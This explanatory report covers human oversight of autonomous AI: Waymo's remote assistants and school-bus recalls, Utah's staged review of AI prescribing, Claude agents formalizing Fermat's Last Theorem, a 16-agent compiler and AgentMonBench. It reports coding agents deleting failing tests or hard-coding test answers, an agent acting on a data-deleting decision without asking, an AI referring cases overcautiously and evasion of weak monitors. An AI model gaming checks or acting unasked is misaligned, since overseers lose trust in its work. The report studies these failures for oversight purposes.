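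Pulling over is often better than stopping in a lane. Waymo designed its cars to pull over when they lose their connection, but on December 20 the connection seems to have worked and only the answers were late, so some cars stayed where they were. Aurora's broader safety requirement is that if an assistant doesn't respond for any reason, the truck must remain safe without help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

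A time limit on each question would give Waymo's cars a similar fallback. After a minute without an answer, a car could either treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross, or leave the traffic lane. Whether crossing without confirmation is acceptable depends on how often an assistant's answer has prevented a mistake. Leaving the lane avoids this risk but requires free space at the kerb, which would run out if hundreds of cars needed it.

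### School buses: cars that didn't know they needed help

In the same month as the blackout, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over how they drove near school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. The US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

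According to the report, the cars went ahead because the software wrongly determined that they could. A car making this error would not request help, so having more assistants would not have helped. The failure is also much harder to notice than a blocked intersection. It became known through a media report of a case in Atlanta and through the Austin school district, which documented 19 violations.

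Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 about software updates. The December 10 recall was another software update, since Waymo owns all the cars and can change them remotely. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

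In one of the later cases, on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin and did ask an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

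Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this protects them only when they can detect the problem themselves. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car in Austin had asked about the bus because it was unsure, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

If the assistant wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits a little longer, but if the assistant wrongly says that they aren't, the car may hit a child. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any "No" to this question. The second assistant would sometimes make the same mistake, especially with the same unclear video, but school buses are rare enough that the extra work would be small on an ordinary day.

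### What regulators have asked about the remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to disclose how often their assistants help the vehicles. His office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which calls on policymakers to act because no federal standards govern this work. The report also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driver's licence but not an American one.

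Transmission delay did not cause the blackout's traffic jams, though the report discusses it at length. The median one-way delay between Waymo's cars and its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds. That could matter in a fast-changing scene, but a two-minute stop is 480 times as long. Overseas staffing doesn't explain the wrong answer of January 12 either, because the assistant who gave it was in Michigan.

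Waymo's letter withheld the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but the company has published enough to estimate it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. February is the latest month for which both figures have been published. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If 70 assistants were still on duty, there would be one for every 64 cars, though Waymo said its staffing would change with demand.

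The ratio of cars to assistants is a poor measure of whether there are enough assistants, because some cars are off the road at any given time and some assistants can answer only certain types of question. A regulator would learn more from how long cars wait for an answer, including during the worst hour of the year.

California's utilities commission collects some of this information by requiring companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims that its quarterly figures are confidential. Waymo made the same claim about its blackout figures at a conference in January, then released them three weeks later.

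The state's motor vehicle department adopted broader rules in April. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Remote assistants need training, a driver's licence, which may be foreign, and the ability to immobilize a car (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Neither document mentions a minimum number of assistants or a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer to its question.

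The new rules also require a company to report whenever one of its cars becomes immobilized in a travel lane, and to say whether several of its cars were immobilized at the same time. But a car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, so a car that waits 20 minutes for an answer and then drives off doesn't count. Under this definition, the blackout would have produced around 60 reports, not 1,593.

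### Waymo's safety record

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

A Waymo filing describes the human benchmarks as crash rates on surface streets, so the comparison may not apply to freeways, where Waymo began offering passenger rides in California in November 2025. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software and the cars keep changing, so many of the miles come from versions that are no longer on the road. These are reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but the choice of benchmark alone probably doesn't explain differences this large.

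The record is much weaker evidence about remote assistance. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't design these requests to help a car avoid a collision in real time, so a low crash rate mostly reflects the driving software. The crash figures also leave out cases where a taxi blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. And a citywide blackout is one event no matter how many cars it stops, so 270 million miles may include very few of them.

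On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes Waymo made then.

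On November 30, Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In 2024, the company had given an unusual arrangement of cones as an example of when a car would ask for help. If the cars on Route 101 entered the closed lanes without asking for help, they failed in the same way as the ones that passed the school buses, but at freeway speed and near road workers.

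## AI prescribing in Utah: loosening medical review in stages

Unlike a driverless car stopped at an intersection, a prescription can usually wait a few hours for a human decision. Two programmes in Utah therefore start with doctors approving every prescription an AI system proposes, then relax the checks as the system builds a record of good performance. This approach is called staged autonomy. International guidance also recommends giving AI agents more autonomy as they prove reliable.

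Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such rules for one company so that the state can study the results. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the two systems may prescribe

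The AI company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares this with the patient's pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything looks right, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

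Doctronic's AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including common medicines for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes that patients taking any of four listed drugs (two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic) should have recent laboratory results on file, so the original list was riskier than that description suggests.

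Nolla Health's programme, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI write initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that adults pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The AI handles only treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's clinicians handle other drugs and take over when a patient's weekly check-ins show that the treatment isn't working.

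### The stages of review

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two doctors independently |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
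| Targets for moving on | Measures such as agreement with doctors, but no numbers | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

Nolla's approval stage lasts at least four weeks and the next one at least eight, so the company can't move to sampling before December 28.

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. The table follows the signed agreement, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes approval of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would be a much stricter test than the agreement's. If 250 patients renew one drug each, a list of 190 drugs averages 1.3 patients per drug, and many of the less common drugs will have none.

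When a doctor reviews cases only once a week, after the prescriptions are issued, a patient may use the wrong acne cream for several days before someone tells them to stop. That is usually tolerable, but several days on the wrong dose of a blood thinner may not be.

### Who is liable

Patients harmed by Doctronic's AI keep their right to sue. The state gives up only its own enforcement against the company for unlicensed practice, and it won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. An injured patient would therefore rely mainly on the courts.

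Doctronic's terms of service made that harder by denying any liability for malpractice and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

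Nolla's contract closes this gap from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for medical harm caused by the AI's output, and Nolla had to submit its terms to the state before launch.

### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

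The 97% is too high, because the second doctor saw only cases where the first had objected, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A doctor who rechecked the other 91% would probably have objected to some of them too. But according to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so many of the objections may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. How a company counts agreement matters, because Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target at 91% but meet it at 97%.

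At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval. In those 22 cases, the AI probably should have asked for help. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, such cases will reach the pharmacy before a doctor sees them.

Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, or about 87 per 1,000 requests. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But referrals limit how much work the system saves. Even at the sampling stage, doctors would handle 280 referrals and 36 to 72 sampled renewals per 1,000 requests, about a third of the total.

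About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

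All of this comes from the approval stage, which was still under way in August. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent evaluation. In a letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. One of its concerns is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

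Another problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If it never asked about dizziness, even a sceptical doctor reading the file wouldn't know that the patient was dizzy. The AI manager in Project Vend had a similar weakness. In a better test, doctors would interview a sample of patients themselves and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

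### What a record without serious errors can show

Suppose each patient independently has the same probability p of a serious error, and reviewers catch every such error. The probability of seeing no serious errors in n patients is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If reviewers see none, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, roughly 3/n.

| Patients without a serious error | Upper limit on the true error rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error would have appeared |
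|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |

Nolla's first 100 patients are a good test for common faults but a weak one for rare errors. A problem that affects one patient in 20 has a 99% chance of appearing among them. An AI that makes a serious error with one patient in 50 has a 13% chance of treating all 100 without making one.

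The true rate of serious harm from acne creams is almost certainly far below 3%. The evidence for this comes from decades of experience with the drugs, which Nolla cites, not from the first 100 patients. The narrow drug list probably does more for safety than the first stage of review. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That is enough to reveal quite rare errors if real patients resemble the test cases.

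In practice, the upper limits in the table are too low. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, each limit doubles, so 500 cases with no serious errors found would be compatible with a serious error rate as high as 1.2%. Some harms also take time to appear. A patient who joins in the last week of a four-week stage will have used the treatment for only a few days when the company counts adverse events.

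Agreement rates are uncertain for the same reason. If doctors agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the company meets its target exactly, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Sampling is weaker still at finding rare errors, since a 10% sample misses a given bad prescription nine times out of ten. It is better at detecting a large change. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and a faulty update raises its rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 1%. About ten patients a month would get a seriously wrong prescription, and a 10% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of those prescriptions. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the chance falls to about 40%. Because Nolla's doctors also review every side effect, its sample matters most for errors that patients don't notice.

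### When full review should return

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it and the patients it treated, but the AI may differ from the one doctors checked by the time they reduce their review. Doctronic's agreement provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI further, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who also advises the state, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes its tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

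One long-term option in the state's slides is to license AI systems somewhat like doctors, with training followed by a "digital residency". Medicine already gives trainee doctors more freedom as they gain experience. But a software company's update to an AI system can be roughly like replacing a doctor overnight with a different one who keeps the same name and licence.

The patients and drugs may change too. Doctronic hopes to add injectables, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes to treat acne patients as young as 13. Good results with creams for adults are hardly any evidence that an AI can safely prescribe contraceptive pills, which can cause blood clots.

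A count of errors can also miss a danger that an expert would spot by reading the drug list. After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. If none of the early patients took it, which is quite possible, their results couldn't have revealed a problem.

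The Doctronic agreement sets out how review loosens but not what would tighten it again, apart from the state's general powers to change or end the pilot. It would be better to agree on the conditions for tightening in advance, because a company that wants to grow has reason to explain away a bad sign. Automatic rules would also help a small office that has about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, according to its slides. The following conditions seem sensible for both programmes.

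| Event | Review to restore |
|---|---|
| A new model, or retraining that changes decisions | Approval of every prescription |
| A new drug or group of patients | Approval for that drug or group |
| Serious harm, or a near miss, that the AI should have prevented | Approval of similar cases until doctors know the cause |
| A sharp fall in agreement in the monthly sample | Approval of every prescription until doctors have examined the disagreements |
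| Missing or unreliable pharmacy records | Referral of the affected requests to a doctor |

Full review after an update needn't last as long as it did at the start. The company can run old cases through the new version and have doctors check those where the decision changes. Doctors still need to approve some live cases, because the new version may ask patients questions that the old cases don't cover.

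The threshold for the monthly sample should allow for chance. If the true agreement rate is 95%, a sample of 100 will contain 11 or more disagreements only about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 85%, the sample will contain that many about 90% of the time. A rule that restores approval at 11 disagreements would therefore cause few false alarms and catch most large declines within a month.

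### Physicians' objections and access to care

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's programme to stop immediately, pending further discussion. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this judgment may stay on outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejected the idea that renewal is low-risk administrative work.

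The state refused to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. This is a good answer to the board's concerns during the approval stage, but not after physicians stop approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians opposes ending that stage unless independent evidence shows that doing so is safe. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and it says board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

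Missing health records are another concern. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function or blood pressure. In its May memo, the state concedes that this information matters most for chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients usually have. It still recommends against requiring the records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and many could lose access. Instead, it recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why they decline.

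The memo also notes that pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from the dispensing history alone. It acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist talks to the patient and may have known them for years.

Access is the strongest argument for both programmes. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. These include the price of the drug, which easier renewal doesn't change. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma. Three months into Doctronic's pilot, the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later stages.

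However, much of the gain in access doesn't require removing the doctor's approval. Patients in the first stage already avoid an appointment, and the AI takes their history at any hour. The later stages mainly save doctors' time and shorten the wait. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a renewal, which is a guess, checking the 720 renewals from 1,000 requests takes 24 hours. At Doctronic's rates, that is a little over an hour of work for each renewal that neither doctor would have approved. That hour seems well worth spending for blood thinners, but it is harder to justify for acne creams, where a poor choice usually means irritated skin.

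## An eleven-day mathematical proof: long runs checked by machine

The Utah programmes depend on doctors' time because no software can reliably tell whether a prescription suits a patient, whereas in mathematics software can check every step of an argument. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The proof has 13 million lines, which a person would need about 150 days to read at one line a second without a break.

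### How Claude wrote the proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in the 1993 version. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check the logic. This is slow work for people because a formal proof includes every step mathematicians skip as obvious. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has five years of funding for a project that would formalize only part of a proof of the theorem.

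According to Anthropic, the agents ran on an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The finished proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that during those eleven days people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, once asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon because much of the proof depends on it. Each such message began a new run in the sense used here, so the eleven days were a series of runs.

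The agents also followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two projects, one of them Buzzard's. An agent looking for a new proof would not have had a published argument to follow.

The biggest human intervention came before the eleven days, which seem to cover only the attempt that worked. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University helped build. It keeps a shared chart of which statements depend on which, so the plan doesn't depend on any one agent's memory.

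### How Lean checks each step

Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects a proof, applies fixed rules to check that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. An agent's confidence and the quality of its explanation don't affect the result. Suppose an agent has shown that ra = rb and tries to conclude that a = b. For ordinary numbers, this is valid only if r isn't zero, so Lean rejects the step until the agent proves that condition.

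On Prove2Me, an agent can break a hard theorem into smaller statements and prove the theorem assuming they are true. The theorem stays open until agents have proved all of these statements. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform compares each proof with the exact statement it is supposed to prove, and rejects any proof that contains a new axiom or a placeholder for a missing step.

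Agents can still waste time on a false statement, because the error shows up in Lean only when someone tries to prove it. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. These reviews were fallible. About an hour and a half before the project finished, an agent realized that it had approved a false lemma. The mistake was a more abstract version of cancelling r where that isn't allowed, and another agent had objected to it. Without that objection, the project would have lost time on the lemma, but Lean would not have accepted the lemma without a valid proof, and none existed.

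This is why the chance of success didn't collapse over such a long chain. If each of 29,511 theorems had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 5% of the time. When a proof is wrong, Lean rejects it and the AI tries again, so nothing false enters the finished chain. Lean's kernel also isn't a language model, so it avoids a weakness of the AI manager in Project Vend, which shared the blind spots of the agent it supervised and could be persuaded by the same bad arguments.

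### What people must still check about a proof

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 3 and less than 3 is easy to prove, because no such number exists. Few people would write that by accident, but a contradiction among ten technical assumptions is much harder to see. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit of machine-written formalizations in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original.

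The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who reads Lean can check it in a minute. Anthropic also ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the statement matches one in a separate reference file. The definitions Claude invented for the proof therefore can't have weakened the result.

In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare some of the proof's intermediate theorems with the original papers and found that several cover only the special cases this proof needs. None of the differences was a mathematical error. But a mathematician who reused "Ribet's theorem" from these files in another project could get a narrower result than the name suggests.

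For less familiar goals, Prove2Me requires a person to confirm the main statement, its definitions and the milestones along the way. A separate agent translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the person compares the two versions. The person then has to review only a few statements out of thousands, but the check relies on the translating agent to notice the same subtleties a Lean expert would.

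People also need to check which axioms a proof uses. An agent could "prove" anything by adding a convenient axiom, but Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof look checked in the editor. The axiom list still showed an extra axiom, and the bug has since been fixed. Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

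Lean's official guidance groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends its strictest checks for both. Anthropic roughly followed this advice. The platform had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements it relied on were true, so the team recompiled everything elsewhere and then built it as one project. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted it. The agents seem to have understood the difference between the platform's checks and independent verification. When someone asked on the final evening whether the theorem was formalized, one agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

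Buzzard then compiled the proof and ran comparator too. Xena's *FLT* (2026), his blog post on the result, confirms that it checks out.

### What software tests miss

Software developers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test of a sorting program might check that 3, 1, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 3. It doesn't check whether the program sorts other lists correctly or whether a colleague could maintain the code.

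In August 2025, METR compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff excluded cases where the agent had found the original human solution online, then read 15 of its submissions, one per task. None was ready to merge into the project without further work. The table shows how common each defect was.

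| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The 25% in the first row is a single submission, but it shows that code can pass every test and still not do its job. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the human developers needed for the average task.

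The sample is too small to conclude that agents never produced usable code. Even if half of all submissions that passed the tests had been ready to merge, there would have been about a 6% chance that all four fell short. METR also used a basic agent, and both projects have unusually high standards. Some of these defects, such as bad formatting, would also be easy to check for automatically.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on a larger scale. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions from five models without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. This figure adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human changes that had been merged years before. Reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that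 broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on their ability. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models would probably do better.

OpenAI notes that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works.

Studies of code that people did merge are more mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote the fix about 70% of the time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half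 as often as human ones. Both findings can be true, because teams can repair a flawed change without undoing it, and Codex was only one of the five agents. People may also have given the agents easier work.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that agents submitted to make programs faster and that people then merged. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered a real improvement on the main workload, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with usable tests, the tests also passed on the old code.

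### A C compiler built by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Carlini tried to make tests good enough for the agents to work unwatched for two weeks. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most standard compiler tests.

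Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents, because an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. He didn't approve individual actions, but when new features kept breaking old ones near the end, he added stricter automatic checks before agents could submit changes.

Carlini also had to step in when the agents started compiling Linux. All 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. He added a test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. This let different agents look for different bugs.

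The finished compiler still had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own tools for the last steps of building a program were buggy, and it failed on some projects. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard but could not fully fix several of these problems, and he warned that people can easily see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

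Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that long unattended runs only look successful because their failures go unnoticed. As an example, Gorman says the compiler "didn't work", but that is too strong for a program that can build Linux and the game Doom. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed with it, though Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over the coding. Gorman's warning about silent failure is reasonable where tests are the only check, but it doesn't fit the Fermat proof, where a logical error would have had to get past two independent kernels to go undetected.

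| | Fermat proof | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | 2 weeks |
| Agents | Dozens | 16 |
| Lines of code | 13 million | 100,000 |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | 140 million |
| Automatic check | Every logical step | Chosen test programs |
| Main human work | Goal, priorities, platform | Tests and environment |

### What a reliable checker leaves to the supervisor

With a reliable enough checker, there is almost no need to supervise a run for logical errors in a formal proof. People have to check the statement and the axioms, but they can do so before and after the run. Watching the agents' reasoning for eleven days would have made the result barely more certain.

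Machine checking depends on the agents having no control over the checker. Gorman mentions coding agents that delete failing tests or write code that returns exactly the answers needed to pass. A developer can prevent the deletions by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, and can make it harder to write code that fits the tests by hiding some of them.

Lean checks a proof, but it doesn't restrict what else the agent does on the computer while writing it, so side effects need separate protection. Even building someone else's Lean files can run harmful code, which is why comparator does this in a sandbox. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the program that was running it. The agents had no permission checks, but they worked in containers, which are similar to sandboxes, so little else was at risk. An agent with the same freedom and access to a live database could delete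 the database and still submit a valid proof.

People also can't use a checker to decide when to stop paying for a run. Anthropic's accounts of the Fermat proof don't give its cost. At the compiler's cost per output token, the proof would have cost about $860,000, but the models used for the two projects may be priced very differently. Buzzard, whose project received £1 million, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

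The agents' own forecasts would have been a poor guide to whether the money was well spent. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. Someone who relied on that forecast might have cancelled a project that was going well. In the earlier attempts, by contrast, agents kept producing work without getting much closer to the theorem. A spending limit and a ten-minute look at the dependency chart each day would probably have been enough to tell a productive run from an unproductive one, and would have taken under two hours over the eleven days.

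Lean's check also did not cover how the proof was written. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and building everything takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repair. None of this matters if the goal is to establish that the theorem is true, but Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of that. The promised results of his project also include additions to Mathlib and a document that helps people explore the modern proof, and Claude's files provide neither.

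Choosing the goal is even harder when an agent finds something that nobody asked for. Anthropic describes how Claude found a new result while working on a problem about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Other agents tried to refute the result and searched 54 papers to check whether it was already known, and a Lean version passed comparator. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians still examined the work to understand what the result meant and how it related to earlier research.

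## Two studies of the overseer's task: finding unreported decisions and timing a takeover

Lean could check every step of the Fermat proof, but most work agents do has no such checker, so someone has to find out what the agent decided along the way and judge whether those decisions matter. In 2026, one group of researchers measured how well AI models can find an agent's unreported decisions, and another calculated when a supervisor should take control.

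### Finding decisions that the agent did not report

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests monitors, meaning AI models that read an agent's work and point out decisions the user should check. It is built from problems such as an agent making a choice while cleaning up old sessions that could delete app data the user wants kept, then carrying on without asking.

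The part closest to daily use, FeedbackTrace, consists of 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor receives the session up to just before the objection. It must identify the decision, explain its effect, specify what the user should confirm, and cite one or two passages as evidence. An AI model drafted the reference answers and people corrected them. A second review, by people who had not seen the answers, agreed with the first on 93 of the 100 sessions.

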